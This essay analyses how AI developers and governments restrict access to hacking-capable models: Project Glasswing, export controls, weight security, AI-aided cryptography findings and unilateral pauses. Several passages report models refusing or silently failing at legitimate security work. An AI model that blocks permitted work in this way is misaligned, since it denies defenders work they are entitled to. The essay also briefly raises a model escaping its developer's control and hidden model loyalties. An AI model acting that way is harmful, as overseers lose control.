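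Anthropic gave defenders access to the model through a programme that its *Project Glasswing* describes as a head start. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. It later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations.

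The partners used the model to search for flaws before attackers could find them. The number of flaws found is a poor measure of how much safer users became, because someone still has to write a patch for each one, test it and get users to install it. A patch can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Users who are slow to install the patch may be in more danger than before.

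Defenders had Mythos Preview for 63 days before Anthropic released a comparable model for sale, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. Fable 5 scored about the same as Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's general index but refused security work outright, according to *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, a post by Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini for the security company Hacktron. Anthropic reserved the less restricted Mythos 5, and later Mythos 5.1, for small groups of vetted organisations. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages by size, whereas Anthropic sold a very capable model to everyone and limited who could use one for hacking.

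### How soon others caught up

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on self-contained hacking problems and simulated multi-step attacks. In May it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed at about the level of Mythos Preview. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 in late April, weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Training such a model takes longer than that, so OpenAI must already have been working toward the same level. Anthropic could delay the spread of Mythos Preview by holding it back, but doing so had no effect on GPT-5.5.

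In July AISI estimated that two open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If the same lag applied from 7 April, an open model would reach Mythos Preview's level between early August and early November, and its developer would not be able to choose who used it.

That is only a rough estimate of when it happened. The estimate describes levels that open models had already reached, and an unusually large jump may take longer to match. Chinese developers would not match Mythos Preview in general ability until January 2027, according to scaling01's forecast. A simulated network may also be easier to break into than a real one that people are watching.

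### Fable 5 and the export controls

The American government imposed its own restriction in June. Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, export controls took it offline for about 18 days. They also affected Mythos 5, which Anthropic restored to a set of American organisations after the government approved. The short notices on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page describe the measure as export controls but don't give its legal basis or the reasons for imposing and lifting it, so they don't show whether the controls responded to a particular danger or whether anything had become safer when they ended.

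Export controls are harder to apply to an online model than to chips. Officials can stop a shipment of chips, but an online model's weights stay in the developer's data centre and foreign customers receive only its answers. To exclude some customers, the developer has to know who and where they are. If it can't find out quickly, it can comply only by turning the model off for everyone.

The 18-day interruption was short compared with a lag of months, and GPT-5.5 remained on sale. The controls did keep would-be distillers away from Fable 5 during that time. They may have had a longer-lasting effect on customers, who learned that a model they depended on could become unavailable within days of its launch.

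Hacktron is one such customer. Pedhapati and his colleagues give two reasons for testing open-weight models, which are export controls and hidden safeguards that make a model stop working for security tasks without telling the user. This is one company's explanation and doesn't measure how demand changed. Chinese open models already had a large share of American use on OpenRouter in the summer, but they are also cheap, so that share can't be attributed to the suspension.

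Hacktron's researchers tested eight models on an open-source web application whose maintainers had recently fixed 15 security flaws. They gave each model the code from before the fixes, without internet access, and counted how many of the flaws it found. Seven of the flaws had high or critical severity, and these count for more in the overall score.

| Model | Weights | Overall score | Serious flaws found (of 7) |
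|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 89% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | closed | 77% | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | closed | 77% | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 | open | 69% | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | open | 60% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | 46% | 4 |
| Kimi K2.7 | open | 46% | 4 |
| MiniMax M3 | open | 20% | 2 |

Two open models beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which also did worse than the company's older, cheaper Sonnet 4.6. Pedhapati and colleagues suspect that Opus 4.8's safeguards interfered, or that its reasoning led it to reject correct findings. If safeguards were the cause, a defender without special access might do better with an open model than with a stronger closed one.

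The software around the model mattered even more. GPT-5.5 scored 89 per cent when Hacktron's own program directed the search, but 49 per cent in Codex, OpenAI's general coding tool. That 40-point difference is twice the gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4. An attacker with a somewhat weaker model may therefore compensate with better software, which controls on models don't cover. But Hacktron sells this kind of software, and it tested only one small application. Other companies' AI tools had already found the flaws, so the test can't show whether these models would find anything new.

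### Guarding the weights

Restricting who can use a model achieves little if someone steals it. RAND's (2024) study of securing model weights lists 38 ways to attack a developer, from simple deception of staff to military seizure. How well they work depends on the attacker. An amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing vulnerability in the software that runs a model, while the strongest states might have more than an 80 per cent chance.

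RAND therefore defined five security levels, each intended to stop a stronger class of attacker.

| Level | Attackers a developer at this level should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | amateurs |
| 2 | individual professional hackers |
| 3 | criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | routine operations by leading state agencies |
| 5 | the highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

In 2024 RAND recommended that developers keep all copies of a model's weights on a few closely watched systems, give fewer employees access to them, hire outsiders to attempt break-ins, and run programmes against insider threats. It thought developers could do all this within a year. RAND's highest security level included some measures that were not yet feasible.

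On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* attributes the assessment to two unnamed people and adds that Reuters could not verify it. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* reports that Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied the companies' security, said neither was fully at level 3. Anthropic had acknowledged in August that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or states using advanced methods, and it doubted that any leading developer's were.

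If these accounts are right, keeping Mythos off the market could deny it to most criminals but not reliably to China. A state that stole the weights could also run the model without Anthropic's safeguards or monitoring.

Rosen said better security would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and limiting what employees can access, all of which could slow research. If only one company adopts these measures, it may lose some of the lead it is trying to protect. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the laboratories should be required to do more. A common requirement would at least impose similar delays on every American developer.

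### Weaknesses in cryptography

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also had to decide what to do with mathematical discoveries that their unreleased models had helped to make. Unlike a model, a mathematical method may fit on a few pages, so a thief can steal it without transferring much data, and a researcher can remember it.

Anthropic published a group of these results on 30 November. They concern lattices, which are regular grids of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. Some ciphers are secure because it is hard to find particular points in such a grid, such as the one nearest a given position. Two American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices with a repeating structure, which keeps the keys short but might also help an attacker. Both are post-quantum methods, designed to withstand quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break older methods such as RSA, but nobody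 has built one yet.

The main result was a quantum algorithm that solves some of the mathematical problems behind the two standards faster than earlier methods, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses. In an invented example, the existing attack on a key of size n takes 2^(n/10) steps and the new one takes 2^((log₂ n)³). For a key of size 1,024, the existing attack needs about 2^102 steps and the new one 2^1,000, so the new one is useless. For a key of size 65,536, the existing attack needs about 2^6,554 steps and the new one 2^4,096, so the new one is far faster, though still impossible to carry out.

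Before publishing, Anthropic showed drafts to outside cryptographers and the American government. More than 20 cryptographers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which concluded that the attack fell far short of breaking the standards. By then rumours had been spreading for days. According to the timeline in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed, posted a scrambled version of the main paper's title on 29 November, and someone had unscrambled it by the next morning. Elliot Glazer, whom thezvi quotes, complained that weeks of secrecy had caused needless panic over such a result.

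In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) blames commentators for not waiting. Whether or not they were at fault, a review involving dozens of people was hard to keep private for even a few weeks.

In a more serious case, the NSA and two other American agencies announced on 2 December that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat and did not name the systems, but the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, linked the warning to Anthropic's lattice papers. OpenAI and Anthropic later ruled out that link in a joint statement.

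The two companies issued that statement on 5 December, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. Their researchers had "separately found weaknesses" in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but not in the post-quantum standards. The companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also promised safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks of this kind.

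Even so, the announcements showed anyone looking for such weaknesses that they exist and that current AI models can help to find them, much as GPT-3 showed Google that large language models were worth the money. They may also have hinted at where to look. In its guidance, the NSA tells operators to remove several methods that are common on websites and in cryptocurrencies, though Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography*, point out that it does not say any of them is broken. The next day Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a widely used method based on elliptic curves. The agencies had to reveal some information to persuade thousands of organisations to replace their cryptography.

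### Two discoveries without dates

The statement is evidence that more than one developer can now find such weaknesses. If Anthropic had kept its findings secret, OpenAI would still have found its own, just as academics discovered public-key cryptography even though GCHQ had kept its earlier discovery secret.

The statement is weaker evidence of independent discovery than the GCHQ case, because historians know when each discovery in that case took place. OpenAI and Anthropic may have reached their results within days of each other or many months apart. "Separately" rules out joint research, but one company may still have heard of the other's success and decided to look too. They also may not have found the same weaknesses.

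The overlap between the two companies' findings could be used to estimate how many weaknesses neither had found. Suppose one company found six weaknesses and the other found four, with two in common. If the searches were independent and every weakness was equally easy to find, the second company's four can serve as a sample of all the weaknesses. The first company found half of that sample, so it has probably found about half of the total, which would be 12. The companies have found eight between them, leaving about four unfound. If the first company had found all four, the estimated total would be six, with none left to find. In practice, some weaknesses are easier to find than others, so both companies tend to find the same ones and the estimate comes out too low.

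The American government has received both companies' reports and could attempt such a calculation, but the public can't. Outsiders also can't tell how many other developers have looked for weaknesses and failed, or found some and kept quiet.

The companies used the findings to argue against slowing research. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within a few laboratories or one country (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She supports responsible disclosure but not slower research. Her company sells encryption products, and both AI developers have an interest in continuing their work, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. Two discoveries at the best-equipped American laboratories suggest that other well-equipped laboratories could do the same. They don't show that a developer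 several months behind could do it today, and a delay of several months matters if defenders use it.

### What the delay is for

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, argued that once a leading developer reaches a dangerous capability, others will follow as costs fall. She called the time in between an "adaptation buffer" and said society should use it to prepare, because stopping the spread permanently would require increasingly intrusive control over computers.

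Falling training costs support her view. If they fall 3.8-fold a year, as one earlier estimate suggested, a capability that costs $100 million today will cost about $126,000 in five years. By then, a government that wanted to deny it to everyone else would have to watch many small buyers of compute as well as a few large companies.

A buffer helps only if defenders can finish their work before it ends. Project Glasswing fits Toner's argument fairly well, because a programmer can often fix a software flaw in weeks, while open models trail the strongest ones by months. But old equipment that nobody can update remains vulnerable however long the buffer lasts.

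The case for a delay fits cryptography much less well. OpenAI and Anthropic expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Matishak and Martin report that an order President Trump signed in June gives federal agencies until 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, until 2031 for digital signatures, and until 2035 for everything else. Nobody knows whether the four-to-seven-month lag on cyber tasks also applies here, but if it did, followers would find the same weaknesses years before the agencies finished. The NSA also says adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. A delay gives people time to protect new messages, but it can't protect messages that have already been copied.

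In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang put more weight on denying access. They want governments to keep AI chips, model weights and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors, as governments already do with materials for nuclear and chemical weapons. They expect rival states to restrain each other partly by threatening to sabotage any project that seeks to dominate the rest.

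Withholding a model can work for a few months against people who depend on someone else's. Most criminals couldn't have trained Mythos Preview, and level 3 security should keep them from stealing it. But withholding it stops working once any developer publishes the weights of an equivalent model, so the policy has to cover every developer capable of building one. Several of the leading ones are in China, and American officials can restrict China's supply of chips but cannot order a Chinese company to keep its weights private. China and the United States might agree to keep certain models from criminals, since both have banks and power grids to protect. Without such an agreement, restricting American models produces the kind of temporary buffer Toner describes.

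The agencies that issued the December warning seem to expect this. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026), they foresee widespread use of these capabilities, including by criminals and America's adversaries, and want to strengthen systems first.

Both approaches leave a few organisations with capabilities that nobody else has. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), treats this as a danger in itself. In the past, people who seized power needed soldiers, officials and other helpers, who could refuse. If AI systems could do that work, a small group with exclusive access to the strongest ones might need far fewer helpers. The paper recommends sharing powerful capabilities among several independent groups, setting rules for their use, and auditing models for hidden loyalties.

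Mythos Preview lends this worry some support. Anthropic's staff seem to have had some version of the model from late February, so for about six weeks one company and a few testers had a tool that could break into much of the world's software. Outsiders had to rely on Anthropic not to use the flaws in that software itself. As thezvi noted, it could have done so and chose not to.

Project Glasswing ended Anthropic's exclusive access to the model, but Anthropic chose the partners, and nearly all the launch partners were large American companies. The partners also can't see how Anthropic uses its own copy. GPT-5.5 probably did more to reduce Anthropic's advantage, because it gave a comparable model to a competitor that Anthropic had not chosen. The short lag before competitors catch up undermines attempts to keep a capability from others, and it therefore also limits how long one group can exploit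 being the only one to have it.

Government control doesn't remove the danger. In June the American government decided which organisations could regain access to Mythos 5. Before its December announcement, the government had privately learned of weaknesses that most of the world's users could not examine. The NSA advises on protecting American systems but also intercepts foreign communications, so it has reasons both to warn people about weaknesses and to keep some for its own use. Publishing everything would remove that advantage, but it would also help every attacker at once. Sharing the findings with independent cryptographers under agreed rules is a compromise, and it worked for the lattice papers, although it led to a week of rumours.

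### Pausing alone

A developer that thinks its next model is too dangerous can also stop building it. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had promised to do this if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the promise in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

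A developer that pauses alone can delay the first appearance of a capability by at most its lead over its fastest rival, however long the pause lasts. Suppose a developer is two months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for six. The rival reaches the dangerous capability two months after the developer would have, so the pause delays its arrival by only two months. When the developer starts again, it is four months behind.

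The leading closed developers are usually weeks to a few months apart, so Anthropic's condition for pausing would rarely be met. Leads are also hard to measure when rivals keep their best models private. Before April, Anthropic could not have known from public information how close GPT-5.5 was to Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's position is reasonable if the main danger is misuse of a capability that a rival will soon sell anyway. Staying ahead could even be safer than letting a less careful company lead. But if the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control, two developers running such models are more dangerous than one. A pause then reduces the risk even if it doesn't delay the rival.

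The condition can also prevent any developer from pausing if all of them adopt it. If four developers are within two months of one another and each will pause only with a six-month lead, none will pause, much as laboratories may all publish because each expects another to. A promise to pause if the others do would avoid this, but each developer would need a way to check that the others had stopped training.

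Restricting a model's release sets a developer back much less than pausing development does. Anthropic gave up some sales when it held back Mythos Preview, but its researchers could keep using the model and went on to build Mythos 5 and its successors. A company whose lead is too short to let it pause can therefore still limit who uses its models. That protects the public from misuse by customers for a while, but not from theft of the weights or from what the model might do inside the company.
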